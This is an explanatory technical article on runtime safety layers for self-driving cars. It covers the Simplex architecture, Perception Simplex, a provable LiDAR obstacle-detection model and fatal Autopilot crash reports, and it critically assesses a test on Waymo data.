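# Runtime safety layers for self-driving vehicles: deterministic fault detection and what end-to-end verification still lacks

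## Why a self-driving vehicle might need two layers

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that software drives instead of a person. The software is usually a chain of stages called the driving stack. Sensing collects raw measurements from cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, LiDAR. Perception turns the measurements into a description of the surroundings, including the positions and types of nearby objects. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go in the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into commands for the steering, the motor and the brakes.

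LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 m away. One sweep produces a "point cloud" of thousands of such distances in known directions. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, points out that this kind of measurement appeals to people who want proofs because each reading is direct physical evidence that nothing blocked the line between the sensor and the point of reflection. The evidence has gaps, though. The small unit in their experiments had only sixteen rows of beams, so its points were close together horizontally but far apart vertically.

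Perception relies mainly on neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the outputs match labelled examples. Developers use networks for perception because nobody can write down a rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Networks are also common in prediction and increasingly in planning, while control tends to still use classical engineering methods.

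Some developers go further and replace the middle of the stack with an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or to steering and braking commands. End-to-end *verification*, a separate concept, is a proof that a safety property holds across the whole chain from sensor to brake, however many components the chain has. An end-to-end model is, if anything, harder to verify end to end, because it produces no intermediate list of objects to check.

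### Faults, tests and proofs

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a bug, a broken wire or a gap in a network's training data. An error is the resulting wrong value, such as a list of nearby objects that omits a trailer. A failure occurs when the system stops doing its job, as when the car does not brake. One component's failure is a fault for the next component, so the missing trailer can be any of the three, depending on which component is being analyzed. Work on safety layers usually calls it an obstacle existence fault, meaning that perception does not report an obstacle that is there. It is also called a false negative. A false positive is a reported obstacle that does not exist, and it makes a car brake on an empty road.

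Testing runs a system in a sample of situations and counts the failures. The results can support a probabilistic guarantee, which is an upper limit on the crash rate at some level of confidence. Verification proves from the system's design that a property holds in every situation that meets stated conditions. This guarantee is deterministic, so it has no exceptions while those conditions hold, but it no longer applies if any of them fails.

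Proving safety through tests alone requires a very long distance. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a fleet must drive until that chance falls to 5%, which takes about $3/\lambda$ miles without a fatal crash. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so Chow and colleagues cite a requirement of 275 million miles (the figure corresponds to a rate of 1.09 per 100 million). When they wrote, Waymo, the robotaxi company, claimed 20 million. A large fleet can eventually drive that far, but the calculation assumes that the software and the roads stay the same throughout, and developers change their software all the time.

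Proof also takes a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it reportedly took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody is going to do that for a whole driving stack, and verification methods do not yet scale to the large networks inside it. Engineers can instead design the system so that safety depends on only a small part of it, the trusted base, and then verify that part.

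### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement is older than today's self-driving cars. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that factories and defence systems could upgrade their control software while it ran. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, begin with the standard remedy for unreliable computers, which is to run the same program on several machines and follow the majority. This works when one machine breaks, but not when the program itself contains a mistake, because identical copies with identical inputs compute the same wrong answer. If a network misses a white trailer, for example, three copies of it will all miss the trailer. Majority voting also produces what they call an upgrade paradox, in which a new version on a minority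 of the machines has no effect, however good it is, but a bug in a new version on the majority takes the whole system down.

One might instead ask three teams to write three different programs and let those vote, a method called N-version programming. Sha examined the idea in a 2001 article that gave Simplex its best-known form. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides with the same title as the article, summarises the model. Reliability falls exponentially with a program's complexity divided by the effort that goes into it. If one team with the full budget achieves reliability $r$, then each of three teams with a third of the budget achieves $r^3$, and a majority vote among three independent programs achieves

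$$3r^6 - 2r^9.$$

For $r = 0.90$ the vote's reliability is 0.82, so splitting the budget made things worse. The slides' conclusion that the single program is nearly always better is too strong. By the formula, the vote is better once $r$ passes about 0.96, and safety-critical software has to be far more reliable than that. The more serious objection, which Foo also lists, is to the assumption that the programs fail independently. No method can assure that separate teams make separate mistakes, or reliably measure how far their mistakes coincide. Networks that learn from similar data seem unlikely to be any more independent.

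Simplex deliberately uses two unequal controllers. The high-performance controller is the one people want to use, but it may contain components that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. The high-assurance controller is simple, conservative and proven. Their outputs can differ as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks, either of which keeps the passengers alive, although nobody would choose to fly in a mask.

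A sorting example from Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the logic. The system has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slower, verified one, bubble sort. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. A single pass then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system runs bubble sort, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

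One can check where a command would take a physical machine, even though there is often no way to check whether the command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might take the system into a state from which the simple controller cannot recover, and to accept every other command without proof that it is correct.

Finding that point starts with the machine's state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and angle. Each physical limit or safety requirement rules out some states. The remaining states, called admissible, form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The switch has to happen before the state reaches a face, at the edge of a smaller set called the recovery region. Switching at the face would be too late, just as braking right before the bumper touches a wall is too late to avoid it. From any state in the recovery region, the simple controller can take over, keep the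 state admissible from then on and steer it back to its target.

Engineers can calculate such a region for systems that linear equations describe well enough. They look for a Lyapunov function that shrinks over time whenever the simple controller is in charge. Here it has the form $V(x) = x^{T}Px$, where $x$ is the state measured from the target and $P$ is a matrix. Under the simple controller, a state that starts inside the ellipsoid $V(x) \le 1$ can then never leave it. Optimisation software finds the largest such ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope, and the simple controller takes over from the complex one when the state reaches the ellipsoid's boundary.

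The car and the wall make the same point with less machinery. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it, and the simple controller does nothing except brake at a constant deceleration $a$. The car needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so the recovery region consists of all states with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 28 m/s (about 63 mph), with braking of 7 m/s², the boundary is 56 m from the wall, plus the distance the car travels while the system reacts. If the switch happens there and the brakes deliver that deceleration, the car stops short of the wall regardless of the complex controller's commands.

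Aircraft makers have used the idea for decades. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. Sha describes the first as operating within the limits that the second can handle. The broader practice of checking an unproven component during operation, and overriding it when necessary, is now called runtime assurance. Every form of it requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

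### The gap in perception

The wall example depends on knowing $d$, which the original Simplex architecture receives from outside. Chow and colleagues observe that only the controller has a proven counterpart, while the conversion of raw sensor data into the controller's inputs happens elsewhere and so belongs to the trusted base. This is tolerable when a sensor measures the relevant quantity more or less directly, as with the angle of a pendulum. In a self-driving car, $d$ comes from a perception system full of neural networks, and perception is more complicated and error-prone than control.

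If perception misses a trailer across the road and reports a clear path, the state appears to be well inside the recovery region, so the switching rule never triggers. Even if it did, a simple controller with the same inputs would not brake. The car can therefore hit the trailer at full speed even when the code of both controllers is correct.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues, 2022) extends the division to perception. It keeps the full driving software as the mission layer, which tries to take the vehicle to its destination safely. It adds a safety layer, a small set of verifiable algorithms with its own way of detecting obstacles. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the mission layer has missed and that the vehicle might hit, it overrides the mission layer and brakes.

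The second perception system can be much simpler than the first because avoiding a collision only requires knowing that something solid is in the way. *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the project page of a University of Illinois research group, identifies a danger in object detectors that decide jointly whether an object is present and what it is, because a mistake about what it is can lead to a mistake about whether it is there.

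### Three fatal crashes

Bansal and colleagues chose to start with missed obstacles after surveying fatal crashes under automated control. Their table lists four crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an experimental vehicle killed a pedestrian whom its software had repeatedly reclassified. The other three crashes involved Tesla cars on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined each of them.

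The first crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph, and the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no sign in the car's data that its systems had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow the car, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, though both were switched on. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other.

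The crash at Mountain View, California, in March 2018 began with a different mistake. A Tesla Model X was approaching a left-hand exit when Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the gore, the paved triangle between the exit and the main road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes this to the limits of the lane-tracking software. With 3.9 seconds and 375 feet (114 m) to go, the system no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car never detected the crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, and struck it at 71 mph. The road was dry, and the car's speed when those 3.9 seconds began was close to that in the wall example, where a car needs 56 m to stop. A system that had reported the obstacle and braked hard then would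 have had about twice the distance it needed.

In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a truck again crossed in front of a Tesla, this time a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph, and again the car went under the trailer and the driver died. Bansal and colleagues list the trailer as not detected. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives more detail, supplied by Tesla. The camera system "did not consistently detect and track the truck", and its detections never matched the radar's. The car's emergency braking required both sensors to agree, so one sensor may have registered the truck for part of the approach and the rule for combining the two may have discarded the detection. The result for later stages was the same either way, but the fault may have lain in that rule as much as in the vision network.

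These four crashes are a reasonable basis for starting with missed obstacles, but fairly weak evidence of how common such faults are. Bansal and colleagues left out other fatal crashes because there were no public investigation reports on them. They think those crashes seem to follow the same pattern, but nobody can check this without the reports. They also note that the system behaviour in their table is not necessarily what caused each crash.

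The three Teslas were also not fully self-driving vehicles. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the scale set by SAE International, the engineering standards body, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The NTSB found that the Delray Beach road was clearly outside Autopilot's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and the Williston road was outside it too. In both Florida crashes, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's overreliance on the automation. At Mountain View, it cited Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone.

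Whether the system in the Williston car was faulty depends on the requirement it is judged against. The NTSB concluded that the car was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and federal investigators found no manufacturer whose emergency braking, through the 2016 model year, was designed for crossing traffic. The system may therefore have met its own specification. It failed only the requirement that a car should not drive into things, which is the one that matters once no driver is watching.

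Another Tesla crash, outside the survey because nobody died, shows that late detection can be nearly as bad as none. In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across its lane in Culver City, California, at 31 mph. According to the NTSB, the car detected a stationary object and warned its driver 0.49 seconds before impact, but the emergency braking did not activate. At that speed, a car travels about 7 m in 0.49 seconds and needs about 14 m to stop, even with the hard braking of the wall example. A detector can therefore support a proof of safety only if its detection distance is guaranteed.

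## How a LiDAR detector can have provable limits

A guaranteed detection distance requires an exact rule for which obstacles an algorithm always finds, and from how far away. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, derived such a rule for an existing LiDAR algorithm and called it a detectability model. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

$$y \ge ax + b,$$

where $y$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ is its distance from the vehicle, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and its position on the vehicle. If the inequality holds, the algorithm detects the obstacle every time. What that promises depends on the meaning of "detects", so the derivation starts there.

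### What counts as detecting an obstacle

An ordinary object detector outputs a three-dimensional box and a class, such as "cyclist", for each object. Bansal and colleagues reduce this to two items that let a vehicle avoid collisions: the distance to the obstacle, with a known limit on the error, and a line on the road that the vehicle cannot cross without a collision. They call these requirements sufficient but not necessary, so another system might avoid collisions with different information.

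Their argument for leaving out the class uses a standard exercise in control theory, the reach-avoid problem. A vehicle has to reach a destination $G$ within $N$ time steps without entering any of the regions $O_1, \dots, O_M$ that obstacles occupy. Write $X$ for the set of all positions, $x_t$ for the vehicle's position at step $t$, and $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ for a function that equals 1 if $x$ lies in the set $S$ and 0 otherwise. The following sum is zero unless the vehicle arrives without a collision:

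$$\sum_{j=0}^{N}\Bigl(\prod_{t=0}^{j-1}\prod_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}_{X\setminus O_i}(x_t)\Bigr)\mathbf{1}_{G}(x_j).$$

The term for step $j$ equals 1 if the vehicle is at the destination at that step and has stayed outside every obstacle until then. But a position lies outside every obstacle exactly when it lies outside their union:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}_{X\setminus O_i}(x)=\mathbf{1}_{X\setminus(O_1\cup\dots\cup O_M)}(x).$$

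The sum therefore depends only on the combined region that the obstacles fill, not on where one obstacle ends and the next begins or what any of them is. Reclassifying a pedestrian, as the software did before the Tempe crash, would not change the sum.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the regions at future times are already known. Obstacles move, and Bansal and colleagues accept that knowing an object's class, such as child or lamp post, helps with predicting its motion and planning manoeuvres. To decide whether an obstacle poses a collision risk, however, they use physical limits to work out the region it could occupy. They count a risk if that region overlaps with the vehicle's own within the time the vehicle needs to stop. If the safety layer cannot measure the obstacle's speed reliably, it has to assume a high one. The vehicle can therefore assess collision risk without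 knowing the class, but it will sometimes brake for objects that would not have entered its path.

An object's height matters only for whether the vehicle can pass underneath, as it can with a road sign on a gantry but not with a trailer. As long as the detector never misclassifies an obstacle as overhead, the safety layer can work with a two-dimensional view from above.

Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous than underestimating it. An underestimate makes the vehicle brake early, which is annoying but does not cause a collision with that obstacle. An overestimate makes every later calculation of stopping distance wrong. Because every sensor sometimes overestimates distance, the detector must keep these errors within a fixed limit, and the safety calculation always assumes the largest error allowed.

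Accepting underestimates also removes the need to find hidden objects. Suppose a low wall separates the vehicle from oncoming traffic. If the detector detects the wall, the vehicle can avoid the cars behind it by not driving into the wall. This works only for objects that are completely hidden, and only until the next sensor reading. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van becomes a new obstacle at whatever distance they appear, and no detector can increase that distance.

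The line on the road is tangent to a circle centered on the sensor, touching it at the obstacle's nearest point, and is as wide as the obstacle appears from the sensor. To judge a detection, Bansal and colleagues project the detected shape onto this line and measure how much of the line it covers. They require it to cover most of the line, 75% in their test. They treat errors in coverage as less serious than errors in distance, because the vehicle measures the nearest point again with every scan.

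### From laser readings to ground and obstacles

Bansal and colleagues analyse Depth Clustering, an algorithm from mobile robotics. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss designed it, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, to divide a scan into separate objects faster than the scanner produces scans. Their program handles a 64-beam scan in about 13 milliseconds on one core of a laptop processor. It uses no training data. Bansal and colleagues chose the algorithm because it is deterministic and explainable, its parameters are adjustable, and its code is public.

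A rotating LiDAR contains a vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at its own angle. The main sensor in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's vehicles, sits at a height of 2.184 m and has 64 lasers, angled from 17.6° below the horizontal to 2.4° above it. The stack takes a reading every 0.136° as it turns, so one rotation fills a table of distances with 64 rows and about 2,650 columns. Each column is a vertical slice of the scene in one direction.

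Take a single column and number the beams upward from the lowest. Beam $r$ points $\xi_r$ below the horizontal and returns a distance $R_r$. Trigonometry puts the point of reflection at a horizontal distance of $R_r\cos\xi_r$ from the sensor and $R_r\sin\xi_r$ below it. The algorithm then computes the slope of the straight line between each point and the point of the beam beneath it:

$$\alpha_r=\arctan\frac{|R_{r-1}\sin\xi_{r-1}-R_r\sin\xi_r|}{|R_{r-1}\cos\xi_{r-1}-R_r\cos\xi_r|}.$$

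Two neighbouring points on a level road give a slope of 0°. Two points on the upright back of a lorry give 90°.

The algorithm assumes that the lowest point in a column is on the ground and works upward. If the slope changes by more than a threshold from one point to the next, it labels the higher point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10°. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss explain that discarding every point lower than the vehicle would fail as soon as the vehicle pitches or rolls, or the road is not a perfect plane, whereas the slope between neighbouring points changes little on a gently curving road.

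A dangerous miss can happen in this step, ground removal. If the algorithm misclassifies points on an obstacle as ground, it deletes them before it searches for objects.

### The theorem

For the basic theorem, suppose that the ground is level, that the obstacle has a vertical face and stands on the ground, and that the distance readings are exact. A beam from a sensor at height $H_L$ has dropped to the height

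$$H_r(D)=H_L-D\tan\xi_r$$

by the time it has travelled a horizontal distance $D$. Let $r$ be the lowest beam that is still above the ground when it reaches the obstacle. Beam $r-1$ then lands on the road in front of the obstacle, and beam $r+1$ passes $D$ a little higher than beam $r$.

An obstacle of height $h$ at distance $D$ is tall enough to catch two beams if

$$h\ge H_{r+1}(D),$$

and the algorithm then always detects it. If the obstacle catches only beam $r$, so that $H_r(D)\le h<H_{r+1}(D)$, the algorithm detects it exactly when

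$$\arctan\frac{H_r(D)}{D-H_L/\tan\xi_{r-1}}>\alpha_{th},$$

where $\alpha_{th}$ is the threshold. The fraction is the height of the single return divided by its horizontal distance from the last point on the road. An obstacle too low to catch any beam goes undetected.

The proof for two returns assumes that the road in front of the obstacle has slope 0° and that the two obstacle points lie one above the other, so the slope between them is 90°. If $\alpha$ is the slope from the last road point to the first obstacle point, then going up the column, the slope changes first by $\alpha$ and then by $90^\circ-\alpha$. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, and any threshold below 45° will detect the obstacle.

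With a single return, there is no vertical pair of points, so the algorithm can use only the change from 0° to $\alpha$. It detects the obstacle if that change exceeds the threshold and otherwise classifies the point as ground.

The argument does not depend on the obstacle's type or colour, or on whether anyone has photographed one like it before. The white trailer and the crash attenuator from the crash reports would both count as large vertical surfaces.

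### An example at 30 metres

In a hypothetical example, a LiDAR is mounted at a height of 2.184 m, an obstacle is 30 m away, and three neighbouring beams point 4.4°, 4.0° and 3.6° below the horizontal.

The 4.4° beam lands on the road 28.4 m from the sensor, 1.6 m short of the obstacle. The 4.0° beam reaches the obstacle's position 0.09 m above the road, and the 3.6° beam reaches it at 0.30 m. An obstacle lower than 0.09 m catches nothing. One between 0.09 and 0.30 m catches a single return, and the slope from the road to that return is

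$$\arctan\frac{0.086}{1.62}\approx 3^\circ.$$

This is well below 10°, so the algorithm labels the point as ground and misses the obstacle. A brick lying flat or a piece of exhaust pipe could be in this band. An obstacle taller than 0.30 m produces two returns, so the slope jumps from 3° to 90° and the algorithm detects it.

Lowering the threshold to 5° would not help here, and it would make the algorithm more likely to mistake bumps in the road for obstacles.

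The blind band changes cyclically with distance. If the same obstacle is at 28.6 m, just behind the point where the 4.4° beam lands, its single return is 0.18 m up and only about 0.2 m beyond the last road point. The slope between those points is around 40°, so one return is enough to detect the obstacle. The slope falls as the obstacle moves back, dropping below 10° at about 29.2 m. The algorithm then needs a second return, so the minimum detectable height jumps from 0.14 m to 0.35 m. That height declines to 0.22 m at 31.2 m, where the 4.0° beam reaches the road and the cycle repeats with the next pair of beams.

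The minimum height plotted against distance is a sawtooth whose teeth grow as the beams spread apart. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that never falls below the sawtooth, which gives the inequality $y\ge ax+b$. The line is conservative, since the algorithm also detects some obstacles below it. For the Waymo sensor, they find that the true minimum stays below 0.5 m throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

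That figure applies to one sensor in one position. Bansal and colleagues later used a simulated LiDAR with 32 beams spread over about 41°, an average of 1.3° between neighbours. At 30 m, that spacing puts neighbouring beams about 0.7 m apart vertically, so an obstacle has to be much taller before two beams are certain to hit it.

An engineer can also use the model in reverse. Suppose a safety standard requires vehicles to detect everything at least 10 cm high. In the example, a 10 cm obstacle at 30 m is in the blind band, so the manufacturer would have to use a denser sensor or rely on a shorter detection distance, which would lower the safe speed limit.

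### Slopes, raised obstacles and noise

Real obstacles lean, and many do not touch the ground where a beam would hit them. Bansal and colleagues extend the theorem to these cases by dropping one assumption at a time.

A leaning surface is harder to detect because each beam strikes it further back and lower down than it would strike an upright one. The algorithm never detects a surface unless it slopes more steeply than the threshold. Shallower surfaces look like road, and often are road. The paper's example values include slopes of up to 8° from American highway design policy, and a threshold of 10° treats these as ground. The paper also changes the meaning of $h$ here without saying so, making it the length of the surface measured along the slope. A panel 0.5 m long that leans at 60° is therefore only 0.43 m high.

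Most vehicles are raised obstacles, because their bodywork starts some way above the road. Bansal and colleagues use a ground clearance of 0.271 m for a saloon car. With the same three illustrative beams and the car again 30 m away, the 4.0° beam now passes under the bodywork and hits the road 1.2 m beyond the car's near edge, while the 3.6° beam hits the bodywork at a height of 0.30 m. The slope between these points is about 13.5°, so a single return from the car is enough. At 28.5 m the slope is only 8°, and the algorithm needs a second return from higher up the obstacle. A car can easily provide one, but a plank sticking out from the back of a lorry might not.

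The formulas use only relative angles, so a constant slope under both the vehicle and the obstacle does not affect them. If the gradient changes between the two, as at the foot of a hill, the formulas depend on whether the change comes before or after the last beam that lands on the road in front of the obstacle.

Bounded noise does little harm. The paper cites an accuracy of ±2 cm for a Velodyne HDL-64E sensor. In the 30 m example, an error of that size makes the 3° slope appear to be between 2.9° and 3.2°. It can also change the apparent angle of the line between two points on a vertical face from 90° to about 79°, but the change in slope is still far above the threshold.

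Each extension keeps the other basic assumptions. For example, the formula for leaning surfaces needs level ground and exact readings, and the formula for raised obstacles needs a vertical face. None of the extensions covers a sloping bumper that is clear of the ground, on a hill, and measured by a noisy sensor. The margins in the two-return case are wide enough that a combined theorem seems likely to hold for most such objects, but it still needs a proof.

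The printed formulas need some care as well. The 2022 paper gives the single-return condition with the beam below, $r-1$, as above. The later *Perception Simplex* paper prints $r+1$ in the theorem, although its own proof and the formula for minimum height that follows both use $r-1$. In the 30 m example the misprint would give a slope of 1° instead of 3°, an error on the cautious side. For inclined ground, the 2022 version contains the slip and the later one corrects it. That slip is in the dangerous direction, because it would count an obstacle with one return as detected whatever its slope. In both papers, the noise bound for two points on an obstacle subtracts the heights in the wrong order, which makes the lower limit negative and therefore useless until one swaps them. (The 79° above comes from the corrected order.)

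None of these slips damages the underlying argument, but an engineer who copied a formula from the page could end up with the wrong limit. This is why people who certify safety-critical software prefer to have a computer check the proofs.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

The theorem and its extensions all depend on three conditions.

- **C1, returns:** every beam that meets something solid within the sensor's range produces a recorded reading from the first thing it meets. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can break this condition, and so can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.
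- **C2, width:** the obstacle is wide enough, as seen from the sensor, for a beam to hit it. With readings 0.136° apart, the necessary width at 75 m is just under 18 cm. A thin sheet edge-on to the beams can escape detection at any distance.
- **C3, ground:** at least one beam lands on the ground in front of the obstacle. The algorithm's chain of comparisons has to start from a point that really is ground.

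The last condition creates a blind zone around the vehicle. The lowest beam of Waymo's main LiDAR reaches the road about 6.7 m away, and the theorem does not apply to anything closer. Waymo's vehicles also carry LiDARs lower down on the front, sides and rear. Bansal and colleagues suggest using those for nearby obstacles, but they analyse only the main LiDAR.

The conditions are easy to state and understand, so a regulator can read "at least 18 cm wide at 75 m" and decide whether that is acceptable. It is harder for a vehicle to detect, while driving, that one of the conditions has just failed.

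### From labelled points to reported obstacles

The theorem establishes that the algorithm labels at least one point on the obstacle "not ground". The definition of detection also requires a distance within the permitted error and a shape that covers most of the line on the road. The algorithm takes several steps to get from the label to a detection, and the proof covers none of them.

The original program smooths the slopes to suppress outliers, whereas the proof uses the raw slopes. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss report that LiDARs such as the HDL-64 produce many of these wrong readings, which a noise bound of ±2 cm does not cover. The program passes each column of slopes through a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a short polynomial curve to each value and its neighbours and replaces the value with the curve's. A filter that flattens false spikes also flattens genuine ones to some degree,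 including the very narrow spike from a small obstacle with only two returns.

The original program also spreads the ground label differently from the model, which examines one column at a time. The program starts from the lowest row, checks each point's neighbours above, below, left and right, and includes any whose slope differs by less than 5°. In principle, the ground label could reach an obstacle sideways through a series of small changes, even though the vertical comparison would have stopped it. The theorem does not exclude this, though it would take an unusually gradual shape, such as an embankment that steepens along its length.

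Once the ground is gone, the algorithm groups the remaining points into objects. Bogoslavskyi, in *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation*, describes the rule. Take two neighbouring readings $d_1\ge d_2$ with an angle $\psi$ between their beams, and compute

$$\beta=\arctan\frac{d_2\sin\psi}{d_1-d_2\cos\psi}.$$

The angle $\beta$ lies between the longer beam and the line joining the two points. It is large when the points are at similar depths and small when one is far behind the other. If $\beta$ exceeds 10°, the rule assigns both points to the same object. This threshold is separate from the one used for ground removal. For horizontal neighbours 20 m away and 0.136° apart, the rule separates points whose distances from the sensor differ by more than about 27 cm.

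Bogoslavskyi calls the rule a heuristic and describes a case where it fails. A wall almost parallel to the beams has large differences in depth between neighbouring points, so the algorithm tends to split it into several pieces. This is a problem for counting objects but may be harmless for collision avoidance, since the pieces together still fill the same space as the wall. However, a procedure that checks each piece separately could find that none matches the obstacle well enough.

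Noise filtering is potentially more serious, because it removes detections. The smallest obstacle that satisfies the theorem may contribute only one or two points in a single column, and a filter that discards very small groups of points as probable noise would delete it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes the separation of ground from obstacles but leaves out the features that draw boundaries or reduce false positives. Their safety layer still uses those features, so the deterministic guarantee applies to an intermediate result inside the detector, and the claim about the detector's final output rests on testing.

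### The test on recorded traffic

The test used recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, in which people have drawn a labelled box around each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Bansal and colleagues randomly selected 16 clear-weather scenes from the 202 in the validation set. They used only 16 because they planned to examine every apparent miss by hand. The scenes included heavy and light traffic, highways, city streets and residential areas with pedestrians.

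They ran Depth Clustering with the 10° threshold. A labelled object counted as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of its line on the road and did not overestimate its distance by more than 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance. At 30 m, that allows an overestimate of 1.6 m, far more than the ±2 cm error of a good sensor, and a safety calculation has to subtract all of it from the measured distance.

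| Stage of the count | Labelled objects |
|---|---|
| Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Remaining after removal of those within 6.7 m | 93,030 |
| Posing a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Matched automatically | 7,402 |
| Unmatched: label larger than the object or out of place | 153 |
| Unmatched: algorithm split the object into pieces | 10 |
| Judged missed after inspection | 0 |

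The automatic comparison matched 97.8% of the objects that posed a risk and left 163 for inspection. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the human label was wrong in 153 of these cases. One label extended so far beyond the vehicle that the algorithm covered 73.5% of the line, just short of the required 75%. The other ten cases were all the same vehicle in consecutive frames. The algorithm detected it but split it into two boxes, and the automatic check ignored the second box because that box failed the distance limit.

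These explanations are plausible, because human labels do contain errors of this kind and the paper's examples show points that clearly belong to a detected object. But the result of zero depends on 163 judgements by people who had designed the test and knew which answer they were hoping for, and all 163 favoured the algorithm. Nobody re-examined the 7,402 matches to see whether a badly drawn label had made any of them too easy. The inspection would be more convincing if outside reviewers classified a mixture of matches and mismatches without knowing which were which.

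The 7,565 labels are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are counted frame by frame. A car that stays in view for several seconds is counted many times, as the split vehicle was in ten consecutive frames. If the 16 scenes are the independent units, finding no miss in any of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss in up to 17% of similar scenes. The true proportion is probably much lower, but this test cannot establish that.

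For a deterministic claim, a single clear counterexample matters more than the miss rate, because it would have shown that the theorem or the program was wrong. The search found none, but the test was fairly easy, which limits the value of this result. Cars, pedestrians and cyclists are mostly far taller than the 0.5 m limit, so several beams would have hit nearly all of them. Bansal and colleagues find the absence of misses unsurprising for this reason. Objects close to the limit, such as a tyre or a fallen box, would have tested the formulas where they might fail. The choice of clear weather also made the test easier by excluding fog and rain, which most obviously break the condition on returns.

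The table also has no row for false positives. Because the definition of detection allows any underestimate of distance, an algorithm that reported a wall one metre ahead in every direction would have scored perfectly. Depth Clustering does not do this, but its false alarms matter a great deal once it can apply the brakes. Bansal and colleagues want future algorithms to have a lower false-positive rate, among other improvements, which would let a vehicle keep the same safety guarantee with fewer needless stops.

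## From a missed obstacle to a guaranteed stop

To prevent collisions, a vehicle needs a detector with provable limits, a rule for when to act on a detection, and a speed low enough for braking to work. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the design, includes both the rule and the speed requirement. Bansal and colleagues later published a revised version in a peer-reviewed journal as *Perception Simplex*.

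### One cycle of the safety layer

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a car has stopped in its lane 20 m ahead. The mission layer's networks turn the latest sensor readings into a list of objects. The safety layer runs Depth Clustering on the LiDAR readings to produce its own list. Only the safety layer's list includes the stopped car.

The safety layer checks whether the mission layer's objects cover each obstacle on the safety layer's own list. The check uses the minimal requirements for avoiding a collision, which are distance and the line on the road, so a mission layer that has classified the car as a lorry still passes. If the objects leave too much of an obstacle uncovered, the safety layer registers an obstacle existence fault, because the mission layer could plan a path straight through the obstacle.

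The check flags only objects on the safety layer's list that are missing from the mission layer's list. Objects that appear only on the mission layer's list have no effect, because the mission layer already takes them into account. The cameras and networks can therefore detect objects far beyond the simple detector's guaranteed range without triggering an override. However, the check treats the safety layer's list as correct, so if Depth Clustering reports spray as a wall, the check wrongly flags the wall as an obstacle the mission layer missed.

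Many of these faults are harmless. The safety layer therefore tests each uncovered obstacle for collision risk, so that the vehicle doesn't brake hard because its network missed a parked car on the far side of a junction. The test comes from *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to improve how object detectors are scored. The usual score, recall, is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and it counts a missed car just ahead the same as one at the end of the street. *Risk Ranked Recall* ranks objects by collision risk and computes recall separately for each rank. The safety layer uses the physical model behind that ranking while the vehicle drives.

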